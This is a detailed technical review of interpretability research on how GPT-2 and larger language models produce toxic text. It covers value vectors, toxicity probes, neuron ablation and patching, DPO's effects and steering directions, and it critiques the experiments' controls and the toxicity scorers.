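After the last layer, the model gives every token w in its vocabulary a score e_w·x, where e_w is a fixed vector for that token. The token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If a neuron adds mv to the activation, the score becomes

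e_w·(x + mv) = e_w·x + m(e_w·v)

This multiplies the token's probability by exp(m(e_w·v)), before the model rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The number e_w·v does not depend on the input. Projecting a value vector onto the vocabulary means computing e_w·v for every token and sorting the results. The vector promotes the tokens at the top. For example, if e_w·v is 0.5 and the neuron's activity m is 4, the token becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times more likely relative to a token whose e_w·v is zero.

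The projection captures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers also respond to what the neuron adds, and GPT-2 normalises its activations along the way. Geva and colleagues found that applying this normalisation to the value vectors left about 64.5% of the top 30 tokens unchanged on average.

To test whether the lists of promoted words are meaningful, graduate students searched the top 30 tokens of 120 value vectors from the smallest GPT-2 model for patterns shared by at least four tokens. They matched 37% of the tokens to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. Patterns of meaning, such as food and drink, covered 24.9% of the tokens for the real vectors and 4% for the random ones. A list full of insults is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, although people do find some patterns in random lists.

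### Turning up neurons that promote polite words

Geva and colleagues tried to reduce toxicity by strengthening harmless neurons rather than weakening toxic ones. They had found that words mostly reach the top of GPT-2's ranking because a few neurons push them up. In each layer, the ten most influential neurons added 1.3 on average to the score of a word that rose to the top and stayed there. These neurons added about 0.1 to the score of a word that fell from the top, so those words fell mostly because others overtook them.

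The researchers took under five minutes to hand-pick ten value vectors whose top words included "safe", "thank", "respectful" and "peaceful". They fixed the activity of the corresponding neurons at 3, a fairly high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts from the part of RealToxicityPrompts most likely to produce toxic text. For comparison, they increased the activity of ten vectors drawn at random from those whose top words Perspective scored as very low in toxicity. They also tried blocking a list of banned words. The table gives the share of continuations that scored above 0.5 on each of four Perspective attributes.

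| Edit | Toxicity | Profanity | Threat | Identity attack | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 52.5% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 27.9% | 6.0% | 8.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors with low Perspective scores | 52.7% | 47.6% | 13.3% | 15.3% | 23.8 |
| Banned word list | 46.9% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 14.7% | – |

Subtracting the hand-picked vectors did more than prevent swearing. It cut threats by nearly two thirds, while blocking banned words cut profanity substantially but left threats almost unchanged. The vectors with low Perspective scores are a rough control for the disturbance that any ten strongly active neurons might cause. Subtracting them lowered toxicity by only a tenth, although it also disturbed the model less, judging by perplexity. Choosing vectors with the same service that scored the outputs didn't help much here.

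However, the intervention may have worked by changing the mood or subject of the text. A model pushed towards "thanks", "apologies" and "peaceful" is likely to write friendlier text whatever the prompt, much like a model steered with Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector. Geva and colleagues did not measure sentiment or whether the continuations still fitted their prompts. They aimed to show that value vectors can control the output, and a change of mood is enough for that.

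### From a probe to toxic value vectors

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for value vectors in GPT-2 Medium that promote toxicity directly. They first trained a probe on Jigsaw comments, using last-layer activations averaged over each comment's tokens. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the comments are not toxic. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), who trained similar probes for *DAPI*, a method that uses several of them, count 15,294 toxic comments among 159,571 in the Jigsaw competition's training data. A classifier that called every comment non-toxic would be right about 90% of the time. (Lee and colleagues give a larger total, 561,808 comments.)

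The probe's weight vector has as many dimensions as a value vector, so the two can be compared. Lee and colleagues ranked all the value vectors by their cosine similarity to the probe, which measures how closely vectors point the same way, regardless of their lengths. They then projected the closest ones onto the vocabulary. The most similar value vector, from neuron 770 in layer 19, promotes common swear words along with "garbage" and "trash".

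Finally, they stacked the 128 closest value vectors into a matrix and computed its singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for, so the first roughly captures what the 128 vectors have most in common. Its top words are a mix of obscenities and milder words such as "losers". The next two singular vectors promote sexual words, and the words for one of them are strongly gendered, including "girlfriends". Lee and colleagues attribute this to the dataset and the model.

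### Subtraction at the last layer

Lee and colleagues tested each vector separately by subtracting αW from the last layer's activation at every step of generation, where W is the probe, the value vector of neuron 770, or the first singular vector. The model continued 1,199 prompts from the same difficult part of RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations. Lee and colleagues also preference-tuned a version of GPT-2 on about 6,000 pairs of continuations, training it to favour the non-toxic one in each pair. They then chose α for each vector so that perplexity rose about as much as it had in the tuned model.

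| Edit | Average toxicity | Fall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | – | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe | 0.245 | 46% | 23.56 |
| Subtract the value vector of neuron 770 | 0.305 | 33% | 23.30 |
| Subtract the first singular vector | 0.268 | 41% | 23.48 |
| Preference tuning | 0.208 | 54% | 23.34 |

These drops in toxicity are much too large to be sampling noise. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with 1,199 prompts the standard error of each average is at most about 0.014. Matching the perplexity also makes the comparison between vectors fairer, since a larger α would presumably lower toxicity further but raise perplexity more.

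The perplexity figures measure how well the edited model predicts Wikipedia articles, not how fluently it continues toxic prompts. Wikipedia contains little swearing, so an edit that prevented a model from swearing would barely affect perplexity. The other quality check, which hardly changed, has the same limitation because it measures word overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real text. Both results suggest that subtraction did no great general damage, but they can't show whether the model's continuations of toxic prompts still suited those prompts.

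Subtracting at the last layer also makes the edit resemble a word filter, because hardly any computation remains between the edit and the word scores. Ignoring the final normalisation, subtracting αW changes the score of token w by −α(e_w·W), whatever the context. With invented values of 0.1 for a swear word's e_w·W and 20 for α, the word's score falls by 2, and its probability relative to a word with no component along W falls to about a seventh of what it was. The edit gives every word in the vocabulary a graded penalty or bonus rather than blocking listed words outright.

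Changing one word can still change the attitude of what follows, because the model uses its own output as input for the next step. If "garbage" becomes "work", the rest of the sentence has to fit "work". Penalizing certain words can therefore reduce hostility, even if W contains no information about hostility beyond those words.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) moved toxicity vectors between GPT-2 models of different sizes, using a linear map fitted only to the models' output vectors for individual tokens. They then subtracted the transferred vectors while the models continued the same 1,199 prompts. In most cases a transferred vector lowered toxicity about as well as one from the model itself. They took this as a sign that models share a similar geometry. The result also suggests, indirectly, that a vector's alignment with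 the vocabulary can account for much of its effect on toxicity.

### Swear words, insults and missing controls

Lee and colleagues list the top words for seven toxic value vectors. Two lists consist mainly of obscenities and another is sexual. The remaining four contain insults or disapproval without swear words:

- "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant", "nonsense" (layer 12, neuron 771)
- "whining", "idiots", "stupid", "smug" (layer 18, neuron 2669)
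- "losers", "filthy", "feces", "apes" (layer 13, neuron 668)
- "disgrace", "shameful", "coward", "unacceptable" (layer 16, neuron 255)

These lists are probably the paper's best evidence that the probe detects more than profanity. A comment that calls someone a hypocritical coward is hostile but contains no swearing, and the value vectors that promote those words point partly in the same direction as the probe.

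But Lee and colleagues do not report subtracting any of these four vectors. The three vectors in their results table all have obscenities at the top of their lists, so the experiment shows that subtracting vectors associated with obscenities lowers Perspective scores, which would happen even if hostility stayed the same. Subtracting the vector behind "hypocritical" and "arrogant" would be more informative, particularly if readers compared the continuations that had no swear words before the subtraction.

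The sample continuations also mostly show one word replacing another. All three prompts originally led GPT-2 to produce the same common swear word, so the samples are not representative.

For the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", subtracting neuron 770's value vector changed the swear word to "it". The new continuation makes the same accusation in milder language and still expresses uncertainty about what is wrong with the woman. For the prompt "Holy", the subtraction changed the swear word to "Cow", but the original continuation expressed delight about a book and was not hostile.

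Only the prompt "You are such a piece of" shows a clear change in attitude. GPT-2 originally completed the insult and repeated it. With the vector subtracted, it generated "work" instead, followed by text about how long the speaker had been working on something. Replacing the word seems to have ended the abuse by changing the subject.

Cho and colleagues repeated the single-probe method in GPT-2 Large and broke the results down by type of prompt. The average toxicity score fell from 0.415 to 0.224. The words their probe promotes most are all obscenities, possibly in part because its training data contains 8,449 obscene comments and 7,877 insults but only 1,405 identity attacks and 478 threats.

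Toxicity fell by 48% on prompts that Cho and colleagues grouped as obscene, 47% on insults, 41% on threats and 32% on identity attacks. They conclude that a single probe fails on the rarer categories, which seems too strong because the score for threats fell by 0.22, as much as for obscene prompts. The result is mild evidence that the probe's effect extends beyond obscene contexts. It can't distinguish the effect on swearing from the effect on insults, because the obscene group consists of sexual and flirtatious prompts, and the insult group includes the prompts that scored highest for profanity.

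Their main method selects from several category-specific probes during generation. Even with a fixed steering strength, it lowered the score on identity-attack prompts to 0.139, compared with 0.315 for the single probe. But the words that the identity-attack probe promotes most include "homosexuals", "gays" and "lesbians". Subtracting this probe makes the model less likely to mention gay people, which could lower the score because Perspective is biased against such words.

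Lee and colleagues' results table lacks two controls. The first is subtracting a random vector that raises perplexity by the same amount. Without it, the experiment can't rule out that general damage to the model caused the 46% fall in toxicity, though the modest rise in perplexity makes this unlikely.

More importantly, the table has no control vector matched for profanity, such as the average of the output vectors e_w for a list of swear words. If subtracting such a vector lowered toxicity just as much at the same perplexity, the probe's extra information about insults would have made no measurable difference. This control is especially useful because Jigsaw comments and Perspective have a shared history.

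### Switching toxic neurons off and turning them up

Lee and colleagues subtracted the same multiple of neuron 770's value vector at every step, whether or not the neuron was active. Switching off the neuron would instead remove only its contribution, mv, which is close to zero whenever the neuron is inactive. A large effect from subtraction is therefore weak evidence of how much toxicity the neuron normally causes.

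Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, tested the neurons themselves in GPT-2 Medium. They used the same number of prompts from the same set and scored the first ten generated tokens with Detoxify. Suppressing the neurons closest to a toxicity probe lowered the score, initially 0.48, by less than 0.08. Suppressing more neurons had little further benefit and sometimes raised the score again. Duan and colleagues say this agrees with Mayne and colleagues (2024), who found that ablating toxic neurons does not reproduce the effect of preference tuning.

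The likely reason is that many other neurons also write along the toxic direction. A neuron that promotes harmless words can contribute too when its activity is negative, because a negative multiple of its value vector promotes the words at the bottom of that vector's list. For one such neuron in layer 10, those words include obscenities. Subtracting the direction from the residual stream counteracts all of these contributions, while switching off a few neurons leaves most of them in place.

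Duan and colleagues also set the signs of neuron activities to shift the MLPs' outputs either towards the probe direction or away from it. Shifting them towards it produced toxicity scores close to 1, and shifting them away lowered the scores towards 0. This fits the idea that the total along the direction matters more than any particular neuron. But they don't report fluency for this test, and changing so many signs could easily ruin the text. Ruined text could still get these scores, since a string of swear words would score near 1 and meaningless text without swear words would probably score near 0.

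Turning toxic neurons up has a much clearer effect than switching them off. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the preference-tuned model, toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the level of the original GPT-2, with almost no change in perplexity.

Side effects of the edit are a less likely explanation for the result of this upward test than for the result of subtraction. An edit might lower a toxicity score by making the text incoherent or changing its subject, but neither effect would normally raise the score back to its original level. The seven neurons can evidently produce text that Perspective scores as toxic. Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the original model, where amplifying toxic neurons tenfold raised toxicity and amplifying the neurons least similar to the probe lowered it. The increase is therefore not a general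 result of making neurons more active.

Lee and colleagues' amplification test still doesn't distinguish hostility from swearing. The seven neurons include at least three whose top words are insults without swear words, along with neuron 770, which mostly promotes obscenities. Amplifying the insult neurons and neuron 770 separately would help show which kind was responsible. The test also used prompts chosen because they tend to produce toxic text, so it doesn't show that these neurons can turn a harmless context into a hostile one.

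### Neurons found in English and tested in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) studied the neurons of mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, to find out why preference tuning on English examples had also lowered toxicity in other languages. They tested whether editing toxic neurons affects text in languages such as Korean and Russian. It should have little effect if those neurons only promote English swear words.

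They followed Lee and colleagues' method, training a probe on English Jigsaw comments and selecting the 100 value vectors closest to it. They ran mGPT on English prompts designed to produce toxic text and kept the 36 neurons, out of the model's 196,608, that were active on average over the next 20 tokens. Then they subtracted a constant from the activity of all 36 while the model continued prompts in 17 languages. Some of the prompts were professionally translated from English, and others were written to reflect a particular culture. The average Perspective score across languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

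English is one of 17 languages, so even a fall from 1 to 0 in English alone would have lowered the average by only 0.059. The average fell by 0.143, so the edit must have changed text in other languages too. This is good evidence against an explanation based only on English swear words.

It is much weaker evidence against an account based on words in general. Li and colleagues projected the 36 value vectors onto mGPT's vocabulary and found that some promote words with similar meanings in several languages. One promotes words for sex and pornography in English, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, among others. Reducing the activity of that vector's neuron could suppress sexual vocabulary in all of them without affecting the model's attitude to anyone.

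The themes assigned to the neurons suggest that the edit also affected subject matter. Five neurons promote sexual content, and others promote words about crime, propaganda or political controversy. One of these promotes "insult", "accusations" and "allegations", words used more to describe a conflict than to attack someone. Another mostly promotes words for women and girls. Sixteen of the 36 have no identifiable theme, and some of these promote word endings or pairs of capital letters.

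Li and colleagues also increased the activity of four sexual-content neurons while the model continued a harmless prompt, "I want to", and its equivalents in Chinese, French and Spanish. Lee and colleagues did not run this kind of test. The original English continuation was about becoming a doctor, but with the neurons more active, all four continuations became sexually explicit. This is strong evidence that the neurons control sexual content across languages, though the examples express desire rather than contempt.

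Li and colleagues report no perplexity for the edited model and no comparison with 36 randomly chosen neurons, so damaged text may explain part of the fall in toxicity. Perspective's reliability also differs between languages. Editing only the sixteen neurons without a theme would be a useful check. If that lowered toxicity nearly as much as editing all 36, text damage would be a more likely explanation than suppression of toxic words.

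## Patching toxic neurons in four models, and a direction made from swear words

Preference tuning lowers GPT-2's toxicity score much further than switching off its most toxic neurons does. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) traced the rest of the effect to small shifts across about half of each model's neurons, in GPT-2 Medium and three larger open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B). They then made a direction from ten words, five of them swear words. Editing the models along this direction lowered the score about as far as preference tuning had. Either a handful of words is enough to locate toxicity in a model, or the toxicity scorer mostly responds to swearing.

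### Preference tuning and its training pairs

The tuning method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training example has a prompt and two continuations, a preferred one (y⁺) and a rejected one (y⁻). Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce

loss = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), with r(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to continuation y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments). So r(y) measures how much more likely training has made y, and the loss falls as r increases for the preferred continuation relative to the rejected one.

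Earlier methods trained a separate model to predict people's preferences and then applied reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both steps with this one formula. The frozen copy also helps keep the model close to where it started, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

Yang and colleagues trained all four models on 24,576 pairs that Lee and colleagues had made with GPT-2. The prompts were Wikipedia sentences, and the preferred continuations were GPT-2's ordinary output. Lee and colleagues generated the rejected continuations with PPLM, using their toxicity probe as its classifier. DPO therefore trained the models to avoid text generated using the probe. If the probe mostly detects swearing, the rejected texts probably contain a lot of it.

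DPO barely changed GPT-2's weights. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, and the toxic value vectors remained. Andrew Lee and colleagues proposed that many tiny changes in earlier layers add up to a shift in the residual stream, which then no longer matches the toxic neurons' key vectors, so those neurons become less active and add less toxicity to it. The 2025 paper, which Lee also co-wrote, finds this explanation incomplete.

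### Patching 256 neurons

If DPO works mainly by making toxic neurons less active, setting those neurons to their post-DPO activity in the original model should reproduce most of the effect. Yang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the original model with chosen neurons fixed at their average activity after DPO, while all the other neurons computed their activity as usual. They took the averages over 20 generated tokens for each of 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

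In each model they patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors lay closest to a toxicity probe, which they had trained on that model's last-layer activations for Jigsaw comments. The models always chose the most likely next token, and Detoxify scored the continuations. In GPT-2, patching lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. The neurons' share of DPO's effect is

(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 ≈ 24%

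| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

(The paper's appendix gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would raise its share to about 18%.)

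Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, which counts a neuron as toxic only if GPT-4o classifies at least one of its ten most promoted tokens as a curse word, slur or sexual term. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2 and 3 to 14 in each of the other models. Patching them gave 19.7% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and less than 2% in the others.

Some of the difference between models comes from their size, since 256 neurons are 0.26% of GPT-2's total but only 0.06% of Llama's. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral has as many neurons as Llama and its 256 had about five times the share of the effect. In all four models, the toxic neurons had far more effect than their numbers alone would suggest, but there are too few of them to account for all of it.

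The exact share depends heavily on how one measures it. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (2024), an earlier version of the study, Yang and colleagues patched 128 neurons in GPT-2 and scored the output with Perspective. The score fell from 0.453 to 0.404, compared with 0.208 after DPO, so patching achieved 20% of DPO's reduction. But when they added up how far each neuron's output had moved along the probe direction, the toxic neurons that DPO had made less active accounted for only 4.9% of the total reduction. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a still earlier version, reported 31.8% for that figure. I would not put much weight on any one of these percentages, but in all of them toxic neurons explain less than a third of DPO's effect in GPT-2. Perspective and Detoxify also give similar results for the patching test.

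### How small shifts add up

A neuron with activity m and value vector v moves the residual stream along the probe direction by

c = m(v·ŵ)

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. A layer's total movement in that direction is the sum of c over all its neurons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 256 toxic neurons have v·ŵ = 0.5 and that DPO lowers the activity of each by 0.1. Together they reduce the total by 12.8. Suppose another 50,000 neurons have v·ŵ = 0.03 and that DPO lowers their activity by just 0.01. They reduce it by 15, although each one contributes less than a hundredth as much as a toxic neuron.

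After DPO, between 52% and 58% of each model's neurons contributed less along the probe direction, and the rest contributed more. These opposing changes partly cancel, leaving an overall reduction.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards the probe direction or away from it, and whether the neuron's activity is positive or slightly negative. DPO hardly changes the value vectors, so only a change in activity can reduce c by much.

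| Value vector points | Activity before DPO | Change after DPO | Share in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the probe | Positive | Less positive | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards the probe | Negative | More negative | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from the probe | Positive | More positive | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from the probe | Negative | Less negative | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only neurons in the top row. GPT-2's shares are so uneven because about 87% of its neurons have negative activity on these prompts, compared with about half in the larger models. The larger models also have neurons whose value vectors promote toxic words when reversed. One such vector in Gemma promotes words such as "idiot", "stupid" and "moron" when reversed, so making its neuron more active makes those words less likely.

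Patching all four groups of neurons at once lowered the toxicity score to 0.139 in GPT-2 and 0.138 in Mistral, below the scores after DPO. In Llama and Gemma, it lowered the score to 0.278 and 0.260, which is about 85% and 94% of the reduction from DPO. Patching can lower the score more than DPO because it leaves out the neurons whose shifts had the opposite effect.

The contribution of each group is harder to determine. Yang and colleagues added the groups one at a time, and in Llama the score fell by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113 in turn, although the groups are almost equal in size. The last group may look most important only because the other three were already patched. Patching the groups in a different order would show whether the order explains the difference.

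A neuron's activity normally varies from token to token, but patching replaces it with a fixed number. Patching the four groups therefore holds more than half of a model's neurons constant, which could change the text for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

Another of the paper's tests largely answers this concern. Yang and colleagues patched the remaining neurons instead, the ones whose shifts had increased their contribution along the probe direction. This froze nearly half of the neurons but raised the toxicity score, from 0.488 to 0.686 in Gemma and from 0.507 to 0.611 in Mistral, with almost no change in perplexity. Freezing alone can't explain why one patch lowers the score and the other raises it. (The score rose even more in GPT-2, to 0.853, but perplexity went from about 22 to over 400, so the text had probably fallen apart.)

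### The groups depend on the probe

The two patches differ only in which of DPO's shifts they copy, and the probe determines which shifts go in each patch. The results are good evidence that movement along the probe direction controls the Detoxify score, but they don't show what that direction represents. A probe that detected only swearing could produce the same four groups and similar scores.

Some of the pattern in the groups also follows from how Yang and colleagues selected the neurons. They included only neurons whose contribution c fell. If v stays the same, c can fall only if m falls when v·ŵ is positive, or if m rises when v·ŵ is negative. This selection would produce the pattern they observe, in which toxic-aligned neurons became less active and anti-toxic ones more active, even if DPO did not adjust each neuron according to its role. Among all neurons, the value vector's alignment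 with the probe had almost no correlation with the change in the neuron's activity after DPO (between 0.001 and 0.004 in the four models). Yang and colleagues call the shifts largely random.

This is consistent with the patching results, since a slight imbalance across hundreds of thousands of neurons can add up to a large total. But it means that describing the four groups of neurons as having separate functions is misleading. The groups are a way of sorting DPO's shifts after the fact, and using a different direction would produce different groups.

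In an additional analysis of GPT-2, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with three perpendicular directions computed from 128 toxic value vectors. The top words for one direction were strong obscenities, for another milder terms such as "stupid", "idiots" and "darn", and for the third sexual words. 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of these directions and away from another. They took this as a reason to keep the single probe, because a neuron could reduce one kind of toxicity while increasing another.

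That figure is almost exactly what chance would produce. If a vector is equally and independently likely to point towards or away from each of three directions, all three signs agree 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time and conflict the other 75%. Knowing that a neuron promotes obscenities therefore seems to help very little in predicting whether it promotes insults. A total reduction along the probe direction could come mostly from the obscenity component, and the paper doesn't report separate totals for the three directions.

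This component appears to be large, judging by the words that the probes promote most. In GPT-2 and Mistral, nearly all of these words are obscenities. The lists for Gemma and Llama mix obscenities with unrelated word fragments.

### Ten words in place of a probe

Patching requires a model that has already gone through DPO. Yang and colleagues also developed an edit that needs only a direction. For a chosen share of neurons, starting with those most aligned with the direction, it changes the activity by a small fraction α:

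m → m − α|m| if the value vector points towards the direction

m → m + α|m| if it points away

In the main experiments α was 0.01, so no neuron's activity changed by more than 1%. Such small changes can still have a visible effect because every edited neuron shifts the total the same way, whereas the neurons' original contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel. If a Llama layer's 14,336 neurons each contributed an amount of size s with a random sign, the total would typically be about s√14,336 ≈ 120s. Shifting 60% of them by 1% in the same direction moves the total by about 86s. On this rough calculation, the edit is comparable to the layer's ordinary variation along the direction, and it works much like steering at every layer.

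Editing 60% of neurons, with the probe as the direction, reduced toxicity below the DPO score in all four models. Yang and colleagues then replaced the probe with a direction that required no labelled comments. They averaged the token embeddings (the vectors a model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary) of five swear words, the mildest of which was "crap", and subtracted the average for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome".

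The table compares the two edits at the same setting. The brackets show F1, the word-overlap check on Wikipedia sentences that Lee and colleagues also used. A higher F1 is better.

| Toxicity score (F1) | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 (0.193) | 0.496 (0.225) | 0.488 (0.231) | 0.507 (0.221) |
| DPO | 0.210 (0.195) | 0.241 (0.221) | 0.245 (0.228) | 0.191 (0.223) |
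| Edit along the probe | 0.159 (0.181) | 0.183 (0.193) | 0.200 (0.201) | 0.098 (0.196) |
| Edit along the ten-word direction | 0.238 (0.178) | 0.258 (0.210) | 0.216 (0.203) | 0.162 (0.200) |

The ten-word direction, which required no training, achieved about 92% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 and 93% in Llama, and slightly exceeded it in Gemma and Mistral. But it reduced text quality more, lowering F1 by roughly 7 to 12%, while DPO left F1 nearly unchanged.

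How closely the edit matches DPO depends on the setting. With 55% of neurons edited, the ten-word direction did worse than DPO in three of the four models and nearly tied with it in Gemma (0.250 against 0.245). With 80% edited, it did better than DPO in all four, but Llama's perplexity rose from about 7 to over 300, so its score of 0.116 may partly reflect broken text. In GPT-2, F1 fell while perplexity stayed the same to two decimal places at every setting, so perplexity seems to miss some of the damage this edit does.

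The comparison with the probe is more informative than the one with DPO because the ten-word direction is close to the control missing from Lee and colleagues' experiment, a direction built from profanity alone. At the same setting, the ten-word direction achieved between 76% (Llama) and 94% (Gemma) of the probe's reduction in toxicity, and its F1 was higher in three of the four models. Anything else the probe learned from Jigsaw's labels about insults, threats and attacks on groups added at most a quarter of the measured effect.

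### Does the direction find toxicity, or does the scorer find swearing?

Yang and colleagues take the result as support for their account of DPO. On this reading, the ten words are enough to capture toxicity. A language model learns a word's embedding from the contexts in which the word appears, and people often swear when they insult or threaten someone. The difference between the embeddings of swear words and friendly words could therefore point towards hostility in general. The edit also acts throughout the network, so it can influence the content of the output as well as the choice of words.

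Detoxify responds to more than swearing, which supports this reading. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports a score of 91.41% for the sentence "Women are not as smart as men", which contains no swear word or insult. If the edited models had kept producing a lot of such text, their average scores could hardly have fallen to around 0.2.

The other reading is that the scorer mostly measures swearing, so almost any edit that suppresses swear words will look like a reduction in toxicity. Detoxify's developers gave a harmless example in Scientific American: "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.7%, and deleting "stupid" lowers the score to 0.05%. Perspective has a similar weakness. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, collected real examples of swearing that its raters considered non-toxic, and Perspective scored 61% of them above 0.9.

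The difficult prompts make this a serious possibility, because the original continuations probably contain a lot of swearing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of a model's continuations contain a swear word and score 0.9 on average, and the other 45% score 0.1. The average is then 0.54. If an edit leaves swear words in only 10% of continuations and the rest score 0.1, the average drops to 0.18. That is a larger drop than GPT-2's under the ten-word edit, and it happens even if the swear-free continuations stay just as hostile.

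The experiment's components are also closely related. Yang and colleagues trained the probe on comments from Jigsaw's toxic comment competition, and Detoxify's BERT model was trained on data from the same competition. The probe was used to define the four groups, and its original GPT-2 version helped generate the texts that DPO trained the models to avoid. If Jigsaw's raters treated swearing as toxic, that judgement could have affected the direction, the tuning and the score. Only the ten-word direction doesn't come from labelled comments, but it isn't a neutral check, because it is made from words that a scorer sensitive to swearing would penalise.

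There is also a mathematical reason to expect a direction made from swear words to imitate DPO. Ignoring the final normalisation, the difference in log-probability between a preferred next token a and a rejected token b is (e_a − e_b)·x, where x is the last-layer activation and e_a and e_b are the model's output vectors for the two tokens. Moving x along e_a − e_b increases this difference fastest. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this to approximate DPO as a shift along a single direction, and notes that the formula is exact only at the position where the two continuations first differ. If many of the rejected texts first differ from the preferred ones at a swear word, DPO will push activations away from swear words, much as the ten-word edit does. A match between the edit and DPO would then mostly show that both suppress the same vocabulary.

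I think the second reading explains more of the result, mainly because the probe's extra information made so little difference. But the average scores fit both readings, and both could easily be partly right, since removing a swear word can also change what the model writes next.

### Scoring the continuations without swear words

The most useful further measurement would be the change in hostility on prompts where the original model did not swear. Each model always chose the most likely token, so every prompt has exactly one continuation before the edit and one after. A researcher could exclude prompts whose original continuation contained a swear word or a common insult such as "stupid", then have people compare the remaining pairs without knowing which text came from the edited model. Less contempt and fewer threats in the edited texts would support the first reading, and no change would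 support the second.

The raters would need to judge hostility directly, since the Detoxify score could fall just because the edit removed a mildly rude word that isn't on the list. They should also rate continuations produced with an edit of the same size along a direction made from ten random words, in case any disturbance makes the models less hostile.

Moving away from the swear words also means moving towards friendly words such as "thanks", "peace" and "welcome", so the edit might work partly by making the text warmer. Replacing the five friendly words with neutral ones, such as "table" and "window", would test this. If the score then fell much less, friendliness would account for part of the effect that both readings attribute to the swear words.

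## Steering sentiment and steering toxicity

The doubt about friendly words in Yang and colleagues' ten-word direction also applies to directions built from labelled comments, which could capture little more than negative sentiment. Experiments that steer sentiment or emotion suggest that toxicity and negative sentiment overlap but are not the same, and that swearing goes with anger in particular rather than negative feeling in general. None of these experiments measured hostility, so its relationship to sentiment and emotion is less clear.

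### Lowering toxicity with "Love" and "Hate"

Turner and colleagues used the same "Love" minus "Hate" vector for detoxification as for steering sentiment. Their method, activation addition, adds a multiple of this vector to one layer's activations at the start of the user's prompt.

In the toxicity test, two models continued 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations. In the sentiment test, the models continued 1,000 film reviews, and a sentiment classifier tested whether the continuation of a negative review was positive. Relevance is the similarity between a prompt and its continuation, measured by a separate text-embedding model.

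| | OPT-6.7B | OPT, steered | LLaMA-3-8B | LLaMA-3, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity | 0.134 | 0.112 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Perplexity | 8.9 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.369 | 0.329 | 0.391 | 0.365 |
| Negative reviews turned positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 41.7% | 66.9% |

Steering with a sentiment vector made without toxicity labels lowered toxicity by 16% in OPT and 5% in LLaMA-3. A lower toxicity score is therefore not good evidence that a vector represents toxicity, even when the vector comes from toxic comments.

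Steering towards positive sentiment can lower a model's toxicity score even if toxicity and negative sentiment don't share one direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the cosine between a positive-sentiment direction and a toxicity direction is −0.3. Pushing an activation 10 units towards positive sentiment then also moves it 3 units away from toxicity, although the two directions are mostly unrelated. The toxicity score could fall even if the directions were perpendicular, because a model that has started a sentence by expressing love is unlikely to end it with an insult.

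The two models in the table give a mild reason to doubt that sentiment is all that matters. Steering changed sentiment more in LLaMA-3 than in OPT, but lowered toxicity less. The comparison is loose, since film reviews differ from web sentences and LLaMA-3 was less toxic to begin with. (The paper's appendix also gives a rise of 21 percentage points in positive reviews for OPT, where its table shows 12.)

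"Hate" isn't purely a sentiment word either, because people hate someone or something. In one of Turner and colleagues' failed examples, they added "Love" without subtracting "Hate", and GPT-2-XL's continuation of "I hate you because" stayed abusive. But they also used a different layer and strength than in the successful version, so this failure is only weak evidence that subtracting "Hate" contributed to the success.

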